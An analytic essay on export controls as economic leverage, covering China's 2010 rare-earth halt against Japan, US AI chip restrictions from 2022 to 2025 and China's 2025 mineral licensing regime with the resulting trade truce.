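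Mining rare earths is easier than processing them. The ore contains many rare earths, which are so alike chemically that separating them takes hundreds of steps. A plant dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than the next, then repeats the process until each is pure. Other plants turn the purified oxides into metal, alloy and finally magnets. A country with a mine but no separation plant must sell its ore to someone who has one. The Mountain Pass mine in California sent its ore to China for years after it reopened.

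Mountain Pass had led the world in the 1980s. China's largest mine had the advantage of also producing iron ore, which helped cover its costs. In southern China, small operators could leach heavy rare earths out of shallow clay with ammonium sulphate, which was cheap but badly damaged the land. According to *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* (Wang, Cook and Teixeira), the government also refunded tax on exports from 1985. By 1994 Chinese output was within 10,000 tons of American output, and less than ten years later China was producing over 80,000 tons and the United States almost none (Vekasi, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, 2018).

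Separation moved to China along with mining, and much of the magnet industry followed. In 1995 General Motors sold its magnet subsidiary, Magnequench, to a group that included two Chinese state-linked companies, and production later moved to China. Japan kept a large magnet industry, so in 2010 it depended on China mainly for oxides and metals.

By then China was discouraging exports. It had introduced quotas in 1999, ended the tax refund on exports in 2005 and begun taxing them in 2007. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, which brought the annual total to about 30,000 tons, 40 per cent less than in 2009. The government said it wanted to protect the environment, but Vekasi thinks it was more interested in giving Chinese manufacturers cheaper materials than their foreign competitors could get, which would also encourage those competitors to build factories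 in China.

### September to November 2010

On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. The coast guard arrested the captain, Zhan Qixiong, before dawn the next day. Japan sent the other fourteen crew members home on 13 September, but on the 19th a court extended Zhan's detention by ten days, according to *Major Exchanges between Japan and the People's Republic of China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2010).

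Chinese officials had expected Japan to let him go, but now concluded that it would try him under Japanese law, which would strengthen Japan's claim to the islands. That night China suspended ministerial visits and cancelled aviation talks. The Asahi Shimbun's *Conditions were ripe for an escalating dispute with China* (2010) reported, citing Chinese sources, that the Communist Party leadership also told government departments to prepare economic sanctions.

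Companies said the halt in rare-earth shipments began on 21 September. The same day, in New York, Premier Wen Jiabao called for Zhan's immediate and unconditional release. China also detained four employees of Fujita, a Japanese construction company, saying they had entered a military zone. The New York Times and the Japanese business daily Nikkei reported the halt on 23 September. The next afternoon, prosecutors in Naha, Okinawa, announced that they would release Zhan, and he flew home before dawn on the 25th.

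Chinese customs began clearing some shipments a few days later. Traders kept reporting delays until mid-November, including to some cargoes for Europe and the United States. China freed the last Fujita employee on 9 October. President Hu Jintao met the Japanese prime minister, Naoto Kan, in Yokohama on 13 November, and on 19 November the New York Times reported that rare-earth shipments to Japan had restarted.

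### Whether China imposed an embargo

China never announced an embargo. The best evidence for one is a survey by METI, the Japanese economy ministry. METI contacted 152 firms and 66 replied. All 31 of those that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. About a quarter said Chinese officials had demanded new paperwork that the firms could not supply, 35 per cent said customs had refused their export licences, and 45 per cent said customs had held their goods in the bonded area at the port. These firms had an interest in making the problem sound serious, but their accounts were specific and agreed with those of Australian and Canadian traders.

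A manager at a rare-earth company in China told the Asahi Shimbun that customs officers had instructed the firm to "stop exports until the 29th". Zhan's extended detention was due to end on 29 September. Japanese officials later told the political scientists Gholz and Hughes that the central government had given the order and that customs houses had carried it out unevenly (*Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, 2019).

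Chinese leaders denied restricting rare-earth exports to Japan. Premier Wen Jiabao said on 8 October that China had not obstructed the trade and would not do so. The commerce minister, Chen Deming, had suggested on 26 September that Chinese firms might be holding back shipments out of patriotism, which comes close to admitting that shipments had stopped.

Sceptics could also point to the quota. Ifri's *Spat in the East China Sea Offers Lesson on Raw Material Dependence* (2010), written that month, noted that exporters were quickly using up the year's allowance and that Japanese officials were playing down the delays. The political scientist Iain Johnston later examined Japanese customs data and found no obvious pattern of falling arrivals. East Asia Forum's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) also questioned the standard account.

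The quota doesn't explain why shipments stopped in late September. Traders had not expected exporters to run out before late October, and firms with plenty of quota left also stopped shipping. Monthly trade data would barely show a halt that began on the 21st, especially as they combine cheap cerium with valuable dysprosium. Gholz and Hughes add that the trade was so small that one ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could have met a large fraction of Japan's normal demand. That is a reasonable reply to Johnston, but it also means that hardly any trade figures could disprove an embargo.

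Chinese customs very probably held up shipments to Japan for political reasons in the last ten days of September. The delays of October and November are harder to interpret, because by then the export quota was running out and other countries were also affected. Wang and colleagues think the Chinese government improvised the halt. The government had been negotiating with Japan over the quota only weeks before, so it knew how much Japan worried about rare earths.

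### What the halt achieved

The Asahi Shimbun's account indicates that Japan decided to release Zhan, the captain, before newspapers reported the halt, though perhaps not before traders first complained. According to the paper, aides told Kan before he left for New York that the release was already decided and that they planned to announce it soon after he returned on 25 September. Kan, who hoped to meet Wen in New York, asked, "Can't it be decided sooner?" Zhan was released one day after the newspapers reported the halt, so many people assumed that rare earths had forced Japan to give in.

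Japan had other reasons to settle. It was hosting a summit in November that Hu was due to attend, Chinese travel agents were cancelling tours, and four Japanese citizens were in detention. The Naha prosecutor said the decision took into account the importance of relations with China, according to Reuters' *Japan releases China fishing boat captain*. Yoshito Sengoku, Kan's chief cabinet secretary, recalled in *The Senkaku Crisis in Perspective* that the Chinese embassy had stopped talking to the prime minister's office before word came of the mineral halt and the arrests. He saw all this as a change of political course in Beijing. Kan already wanted to make the announcement sooner, and the mineral halt seems to have brought it forward by a day or two at most.

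China got nothing else, as Japan refused its demands for an apology and compensation. The delays continued for weeks after Zhan returned home, which makes little sense if they were meant as coercion. They also hurt Chinese factories that needed Japanese components containing rare earths. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, argues that complaints from these factories helped to end the stoppage.

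The pressure also hardened Japanese opinion, much as the oil embargo had increased American sympathy for Israel. *Troubled Waters* (Przystup, 2011) reports that in a Yomiuri poll in early October, 72 per cent of respondents called the release inappropriate and 90 per cent wanted the government to assert its position on the islands more forcefully. In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands from their private owner. The Chinese press discussed cutting off rare earths again, but the Chinese government didn't do it.

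### The price spike and how buyers adjusted

The largest price rises came in the summer of 2011, months after normal shipments had resumed. Cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram before the crisis to $150.55, a 36-fold increase, according to Human Progress. The shortage formula used for oil in 1973 implies that a shortfall of only 16 per cent would cause a rise of that size at a price elasticity of −0.05, or 30 per cent at −0.1. The quota cut could easily have caused such a shortfall, because the quota limited weight and so gave exporters a reason to fill it with expensive elements rather than cerium, one of the cheapest.

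Buyers made the shortage worse by hoarding. RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance* says that Japanese companies' rush to build up stocks inflated a price bubble that lasted more than a year. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had stored a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, which it could recycle into new magnets. Its customers could have drawn on this reserve during the crisis but instead asked Santoku to double it.

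Prices then fell to their old level about as quickly as they had risen. Gholz and Hughes chose the episode because it should have been close to ideal for the side imposing sanctions. China controlled the supply, Japan was the main foreign buyer, and Japanese industries seemed unable to do without rare earths. They found that Japan still avoided most of the damage, for three reasons.

Investors had already started building mines outside China. Lynas was developing one in Australia, with a separation plant in Malaysia, and Molycorp was reopening Mountain Pass. Neither could send Japan useful quantities in autumn 2010, so they do not explain how factories got through those months. But the two companies limited how long China could expect to keep its near-monopoly, and high prices made it much easier for them to raise money.

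Chinese exporters evaded the rules. By one industry estimate, almost half of the rare earths that left China before 2010 came from illegal mines. The government could not police thousands of small producers, and smugglers moved their output through neighbouring countries. Japanese trading houses also began buying through third countries, so the cargo was no longer labelled for Japan when it passed Chinese customs. Laos, which had no working rare-earth mine, appeared in Japan's import statistics for the first time in 2011.

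Users also found that they needed smaller amounts of rare earths, and demand for some elements never recovered. Oil refineries temporarily switched to other catalysts, and some glass makers polished with zirconium instead of cerium (Human Progress, *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*; Seaman). Hitachi Metals developed motor magnets with less dysprosium. Many of these changes had been possible before 2010 but were not worth the trouble while rare earths were cheap.

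In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and Schymik (2025) find that China's restrictions spurred innovation among foreign industries that used rare earths. They argue that this response can be strong enough to leave those industries better off than before. Their result concerns the restrictions on all foreign buyers, which lasted for years, not the few weeks when Chinese customs singled out Japan.

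It is less clear how far the case applies to a longer embargo. A company with two or three months of stock can survive a two-month stoppage without any of these adjustments, and new mines and magnets took years to develop. Gholz and Hughes also concede that China may never have been fully committed to the embargo. But they show that even a market share above 90 per cent is a poor guide to the damage a supplier can do.

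### Separating politics from prices

Japan began buying rare earths from more countries after 2010, but the quota cut and the price rise might have caused this even without the dispute over the islands. Vekasi tried to separate the causes with monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014. She measured how widely each country spread its imports, using a version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index that runs from 0, when all imports come from one supplier, towards 1. Japan's score rose from about 0.2 before the crisis to about 0.6.

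She used a vector error correction model, which suits figures that drift together over time. For each month, it relates the change in the index to recent changes in Chinese prices and in the unused quota, and to how far all three have strayed from their usual relationship. She added a variable equal to 0 before September 2010 and 1 afterwards. For Japan, its coefficient was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.031. If prices and quotas stay the same, the estimates imply a lasting rise in the index of about 0.25, more than half of the actual change. Neither prices nor quotas had a statistically significant effect.

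The comparison with the United States makes this persuasive. American buyers faced the same Chinese quotas and much the same prices, but their country had no island dispute with China. Their coefficient was only 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Vekasi concludes that fear of political pressure, rather than the market, drove Japan to diversify.

A variable that marks the whole period from September 2010 onward also captures the effects of anything else that later happened to Japan alone, such as the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. To reduce this problem, Vekasi replaced it with the volume of Google searches for rare earths, which jumped during the crisis and then fell, and again found an effect for Japan but not for the United States. Her index also counts Chinese material shipped through Vietnam as Vietnamese, so some of the diversification it measures was not real. Companies would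 have reacted the same way to a rumour they believed, so the result does not show whether China ordered an embargo.

### Japan's programme

The Japanese government acted within days. On 1 October 2010 METI invited companies to apply for subsidies worth about 42 billion yen (then $513 million), meant to cut reliance on China by a third. It approved 160 projects at 110 companies. Of the projects, 65 were to use less rare earth or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling, and only seven were to find new suppliers. Diplomats also pursued mining deals in Kazakhstan, Mongolia, India and Vietnam.

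The most important deal was with Lynas. In 2011 Japan's state resources agency, JOGMEC, and the trading house Sojitz provided $250 million in exchange for a long-term share of its output. When prices collapsed, both new Western producers, Molycorp and Lynas, lost money. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, but Lynas survived, largely because its Japanese lenders eased its loan terms. The lenders were paying to keep a supplier outside China that would probably have failed without their support.

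There were many recycling projects, but their results were limited. Magnet makers learned to recover up to 30 per cent of their raw material from waste in their own factories, but collecting magnets from old cars and appliances is much harder, and RUSI does not expect this to become commercial until the 2030s. RUSI also says the effort to avoid Chinese materials was one reason Japanese carmakers favoured hydrogen over batteries, which helped Chinese firms take the lead in electric cars.

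In March 2012 Japan also joined the United States and the European Union in a World Trade Organization case against China's export restrictions. It was Japan's first WTO complaint against China. China argued that the quotas conserved a limited resource and protected the environment. The judges rejected this argument in 2014, mainly because China had not restricted its own industries in the same way, and China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015. By then prices had been low for some time and exporters were no longer filling the quotas.

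Yang, a political scientist in Taiwan, argues that China's failure to control prices led it to tighten its control over the industry. The government merged the mines into six state-owned groups, limited production and began building a system to trace rare earths from the mine onwards. These measures addressed the smuggling that had undermined the 2010 restrictions.

### How dependent Japan remained

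China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 82 per cent in 2010 to a low of 49 per cent in the first half of 2012. Seaman's figures show that this came mostly from lower demand in Japan rather than from diversification. Japan imported 28,500 tons in 2010 and only 6,100 in the first six months of 2012. At that pace, it was buying about 17,000 tons a year less from China than in 2010, and only about 1,000 tons more from other countries. Demand fell partly because of efficiency and substitution, but also because of the weak economy, the earthquake and perhaps the stocks that companies had built up.

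Some of the imports from other countries originated in China. Vietnam supplied nearly 13 per cent of the total in 2012 and Laos almost 2 per cent, though neither yet mined significant amounts. If all of that material came from China, China's true share was about 64 per cent.

| Period | China's share of Japan's imports | Cost multiplier if China cut it off, at *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 82% | 5.6 |
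| First half of 2012, direct imports | 49% | 2.0 |
| First half of 2012, with Vietnam and Laos | 64% | 2.8 |
| Early 2018 | about 60% | 2.5 |
| 2025 | roughly 60 to 70% | 2.5 to 3.3 |

The share rose again as Chinese material became cheap and the fear of another embargo faded. Japan was still much less exposed in 2025 than in 2010, because the multiplier had fallen by roughly half. The improvement was greater by value, and by 2018 Japan was spending more on rare earths from the rest of Asia than from China. Much of this non-Chinese supply came from Lynas's plant in Malaysia, which mainly supplied light elements such as neodymium.

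Japan remained almost entirely dependent on China for dysprosium and terbium. Lynas's ore contains little of either, and the company did not begin separating them until 2025. China now mined a smaller share of the world's rare earths, about 60 per cent, but still did around 90 per cent of the processing. When China imposed new export controls in 2025 and later restricted sales to Japan again, a carmaker with a secure supply of neodymium could therefore still lack the dysprosium it needed for heat-resistant motors.

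## How the United States came to restrict AI chips, 2022 to January 2025

In 2010 China could stop rare earths at its own ports, but the United States could not do the same with AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and they can reach a Chinese buyer without passing through the United States. When the US government restricted the chips on 7 October 2022, it therefore claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make with American tools. It needed allies' help where that claim was weak.

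### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose Nvidia's engineers in California design a processor and send the files to TSMC. TSMC projects the circuits onto silicon with Dutch lithography machines, then etches and inspects the layers with American equipment. It mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. A distributor in Taiwan wants to sell the assembled chip to a company in Shanghai.

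American export law has long applied to goods shipped from the United States. It also applies to foreign products with enough American content, usually 25 per cent of their value. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a foreign missile with an American rocket engine. An AI chip made abroad could escape both tests because the American contribution is mainly designs, software and machines that stay in the factory.

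The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), has three conditions:

1. The chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or comes from a factory where a major piece of equipment is such a product. TSMC's American etching machines are enough.
2. The chip exceeds the performance limits in the rule.
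3. The seller knows, or has reason to know, that the chip is going to China, by itself or inside a computer.

A chip that meets all three conditions falls under American law wherever it is. The Taiwanese distributor then needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, whose default is to refuse.

The Korean memory makes no difference to this sale, because the department judges the finished processor as a whole. Until December 2024, Samsung could legally ship memory to China when it was sold separately, and Huawei put it into its own AI chips. The department then set a limit for memory too, which covered Samsung and SK Hynix under the direct product rule because both use American machines.

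The department's export control bureau has only a few hundred employees, so it relies on companies to police themselves. TSMC and Samsung have good reason to comply, since they risk heavy penalties and the loss of the American machines, parts and servicing they depend on. The first Trump administration used this dependence in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei designed. A Chinese company that has already lost its American suppliers has much less to fear, and CSIS reports that Washington did not expect firms inside China to obey.

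### Where allied consent begins

A chip control achieves little if China can buy the machines to make the chips itself. American companies lead in several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines for which American firms have no substitute. In 2022 the direct product rule did not cover most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sold. An American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

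The Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment in 2023, under their own laws. The Dutch government required licences for more types of lithography machine, and Japan required them for 23 types of equipment. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, most allies can restrict a particular product but have no equivalent of the direct product rule and no chip controls aimed at China as a whole. The main international forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can add an item only if every member agrees, and Russia is a member. China's ambassador to the Netherlands also warned that Dutch cooperation would have consequences.

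In December 2024 Washington extended its export controls to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American tools. Nearly every chip is made that way, so the rule could cover almost any such machine in the world. But it exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan were not exempt, but could become so by adopting equivalent controls. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that Germany could lose its exemption if it did not align with the American controls.

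Washington was therefore mildly coercing its allies, who could remove the restriction by changing their policy. Pushing them much further would have been risky, because a government that resented the American claim could tell its companies to ignore it, and the United States needed those companies' goods as much as the companies needed American machines.

### Denial as the stated aim

For years the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Three weeks before the first rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that this was no longer enough for advanced chips and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, 2022). In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States would not let China catch up in AI. The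 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry.

None of these aims was a demand China could have met. Officials worried about nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and mass surveillance. They also believed that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell civilian from military buyers, so a promise of peaceful use would not have satisfied them.

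The timing also suggests that the aim was denial rather than a concession. A government that wants a concession announces its threat and gives the other side time to answer, but the first three rules left China little time. The 2022 rule took full effect within two weeks, and most of the 2023 and 2024 rules within about a month. The January 2025 rule gave companies 120 days to comply with most of its provisions, but it applied worldwide. When companies asked for more notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

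The United States bargained with China over some secondary issues but never offered to relax the chip limits. In late 2022, the Commerce Department took about two dozen Chinese companies off a watch list after Beijing let American officials inspect them.

### Four rules and the chips designed to fit them

The government wanted American firms to keep earning money from less advanced chips in China, so it had to limit how advanced the chips they sold there could be. Each time it set a limit, Nvidia designed new products just below it.

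The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the links between chips, which matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Both limits evidently came from the A100, according to a Worldcrunch article that likened AI chips to enriched uranium and chipmaking machines to centrifuges.

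Nvidia needed to get under only one of the two export limits, which covered processing speed and the speed of links between chips. It cut the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing speed unchanged and sold the modified chip as the A800. It changed the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that hundreds of thousands of these modified chips went to China.

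| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

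In October 2023 the department dropped the link limit, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. Buyers could still have combined many smaller chips, so the department also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring 1,600 or more was restricted if its density reached 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that this was just below the A100's 6.04. Chips somewhat below these limits needed an expedited licence for China.

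The 2023 rule also dealt with diversion. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the rule extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through foreign cloud services.

Nvidia responded next with the H20, which used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the circuitry switched off. The full area still counted, which kept the density low. The H20 needed no licence because it scored just under 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. It had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model runs, so the H20 was much more useful for that work than one would expect from its score.

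In December 2024, the department's main new target was memory. It set the limit by bandwidth density, which is the data a memory stack can move each second divided by the stack's area. Stacks above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre required a licence. Every high-bandwidth stack then in production exceeded that limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Some older memory with a density below 3.3 could still go to China under strict conditions. HBM2, a type introduced in 2016, has a density of about 2.8, and the HBM3 in an H100 has a density of nearly 7.

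The same package restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Some of the equipment controls were meant to obstruct multipatterning, in which a factory uses older lithography machines in several passes to print a pattern too fine for one. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, relied on this technique because it could not buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

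The last major rule, of 13 January 2025, applied to the whole world. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, adversaries such as China and Russia could buy none, and about 120 other countries faced caps. The standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of processing performance per country, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. It targeted chips and computing services that reached China through third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also began to use chip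 licences in bargaining with other states.

### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese companies bought the chips that each set of rules still allowed while they could. By August 2023, four of China's largest internet firms had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s, according to the Financial Times. In 2024, Chinese companies bought about a million H20s, equal in processing performance to about 150,000 H100s.

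Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security later estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If those were H100s, they provided nearly as much processing performance as all the H20s that Nvidia sold legally. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

China also stockpiled equipment and memory for making its own chips. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Most of this spending was legal and was for ordinary chips, but industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies to get American equipment that the rules denied them. The memory controls came especially late, and analysts later put Huawei's stockpile at about 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend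 910C processors. The day after the rule appeared, ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* raised the possibility that stockpiling had already made it partly obsolete.

### Chinese chips and memory

SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2023, which many observers had thought impossible without extreme-ultraviolet machines. SemiAnalysis placed Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor made by SMIC at 7 nanometres, between the A100 and the H100 in performance. SMIC had trouble making these processors in large numbers. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

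Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 500,000. Some of the chips contained processors that Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered from TSMC in Taiwan. A laboratory found one of these processors inside a Huawei product in October 2024, and American officials later put their number at more than two million. In January 2025, when Huawei already had the processors, the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless a trusted company had designed or packaged it.

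China was further behind in memory. CXMT, its main producer of working memory, roughly tripled its capacity between 2022 and 2024. But in high-bandwidth memory it was only starting on HBM2, a type introduced in 2016. Huawei's AI chips therefore still depended on Korean memory, and a stockpile of 13 million stacks would last a few years at most.

### The models Chinese laboratories trained

DeepSeek, a laboratory owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024, having trained it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 did as well or better on most of the tests DeepSeek published. Much of the saving came from designing V3 to use only about a twentieth of its parameters for each word. DeepSeek's engineers also worked around the H800's slow links, the one feature Nvidia had been forced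 to reduce by the 2022 rule. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips.

In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Its release surprised American investors so much that the Nasdaq share index fell by 3.1 per cent in one day. CSIS notes that H800s were unrestricted until October 2023, so R1 shows what a good laboratory could do with chips that the first rule allowed. It is weaker evidence of what the same laboratory could have done with only H20s and Huawei processors, though many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

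DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. He had an interest in saying so, but his complaint is consistent with estimates of chip orders. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, while Microsoft ordered 485,000 full-performance ones. If all of ByteDance's chips had been H20s, they would have matched about 34,000 H100s in processing performance, a fourteenth of Microsoft's order. By January 2025 the controls had left Chinese companies with much less compute than their American competitors, but the best Chinese laboratories had still built models nearly as good.

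### China's controls on gallium, germanium and antimony

China's first retaliatory export controls covered three minor metals. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and fast-charging electronics, germanium in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium, 60 per cent of its refined germanium and just under half of its mined antimony.

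On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch published their equipment controls, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Exports of both fell to zero that month, then resumed as officials began to approve licences. China extended the licence requirement to antimony on 15 September 2024. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American memory controls, it banned sales of all three metals to the United States. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* notes that China also barred exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The ban on metals applied to companies in other countries that resold Chinese metal to American buyers, much as Washington claimed authority over foreign chips.

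Gallium and germanium prices in Europe roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Antimony prices rose more, from about $12,000 a ton at the start of 2024 to $39,000 in late November. China's direct trade in gallium and germanium with the United States had largely ended before the ban, and Chinese customs recorded no shipments of either metal to American buyers in the first ten months of 2024.

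The formula for the cost of a cutoff implies that losing 98 per cent of the gallium supply multiplies its cost by 50 at an elasticity of 2. Prices rose far less because China kept licensing sales to other countries, and some of that metal could still reach the United States through them. The United States used about 20 tons of gallium a year, worth roughly $12 million even at the higher price. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent of its output. A shortage could still seriously harm a radar or missile programme that had no substitute.

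China attached no public demand to these controls, but it probably hoped to discourage further American ones. If so, it failed, because Washington tightened the chip rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. Buyers also found ways around the Chinese ban. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, according to Reuters, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Both countries produce little antimony of their own.

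## China's rare-earth controls of 2025 and 2026

In 2010 China denied that it was holding back rare earths, and it could not stop traders from sending them to Japan through other countries. In 2023 it adopted a more precise method, requiring export licences for gallium, and in April 2025 it began requiring them for rare earths. Within about two months several carmakers had stopped production lines. The 2010 episode had suggested that buyers adjust before they suffer much harm, but after these stoppages that looked less like a general rule.

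### Licences for named elements

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on goods from nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and for magnets that contain them. It left neodymium, in which it had some competitors, off the list. Chinese plants separated nearly all the world's dysprosium and terbium, so China restricted the ingredients that buyers would find hardest to get elsewhere.

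Before a German motor manufacturer could buy heat-resistant magnets from China, its supplier now had to get approval from the Chinese commerce ministry, which could take 45 working days. The supplier had to name the company that would finally use the magnets and say what they were for. Some foreign companies complained that officials also asked for photographs of their products, production details and lists of customers. The government could learn from this paperwork which companies needed which magnets, and therefore where refusing an application would do the most damage.

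The controls cover named elements, so they do not push exporters to drop cheap cerium, as the 2010 quota on total weight did. Resale is riskier because a buyer that passes material to a barred company breaks a written promise and may lose its own supply. Customs officers no longer have to enforce an unwritten order that their government denies giving. The ministry can approve, delay or refuse each application under published rules, and it can treat buyers from different countries differently.

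On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five more rare earths and, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), some industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. Other governments were most alarmed that the controls applied to goods made outside China. *Divide and Rule?* (2026), by the trade economist Simon Evenett, explains that a foreign company would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or if its production had involved Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology. Five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $50 magnet made in Japan would have been enough to require approval. The usual American threshold for foreign goods is 25 per cent.

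China's rare-earth controls were its counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule. China planned to refuse most licences for military users and to judge semiconductor uses case by case. Chinese inspectors could not have tested every magnet, so China would have relied on foreign firms' fear of losing their supplies, much as the United States does with TSMC. The rule for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect, so nobody knows how many firms would have obeyed it.

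### Factory stoppages and the Busan agreement

China's magnet exports in May 2025 fell about three-quarters from a year earlier. Some manufacturers held only about a week's stock. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan, Indian carmakers cut output, and Ford closed an SUV plant in Chicago for a week. Nissan also reported disruption, according to CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*.

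China made 93 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which gives a cost multiplier of 14 at an elasticity of 2. But its market share had been just as high in 2010, and the stage of production made more difference. In 2010 Japan ran short of oxides and metals, which pass through several more factories, each with its own stock, before reaching a car. In 2025 the shortage was often of finished magnets cut to fit a particular motor, and a carmaker with a week's supply had no time to redesign the motor.

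In May 2025 China and the United States agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs for 90 days, but China was slow to approve the mineral licences. The United States responded by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In London in June, China promised to approve licences faster and the United States promised to lift those restrictions, which it did by early July.

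The next clash began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. China announced its October regime ten days later, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October Trump and President Xi Jinping met near Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October regime and, soon afterwards, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The United States suspended the extension of its blacklist.

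China also promised general licences, which last a year and set a volume for each customer. Evenett reports that these mainly help buyers with a record of purchases. European officials said China was approving about 75 per cent of applications by December, up from 50 per cent in October. The licence requirement of April 2025, which had stopped the factories, stayed in force.

### What the minerals won from Washington

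The clearest American concession was suspending the blacklist rule, which would have added thousands of Chinese groups to the list. Before China acted, Washington had shown no sign of wanting to delay the rule. It then suspended the rule in explicit exchange for China suspending its October controls for the same period.

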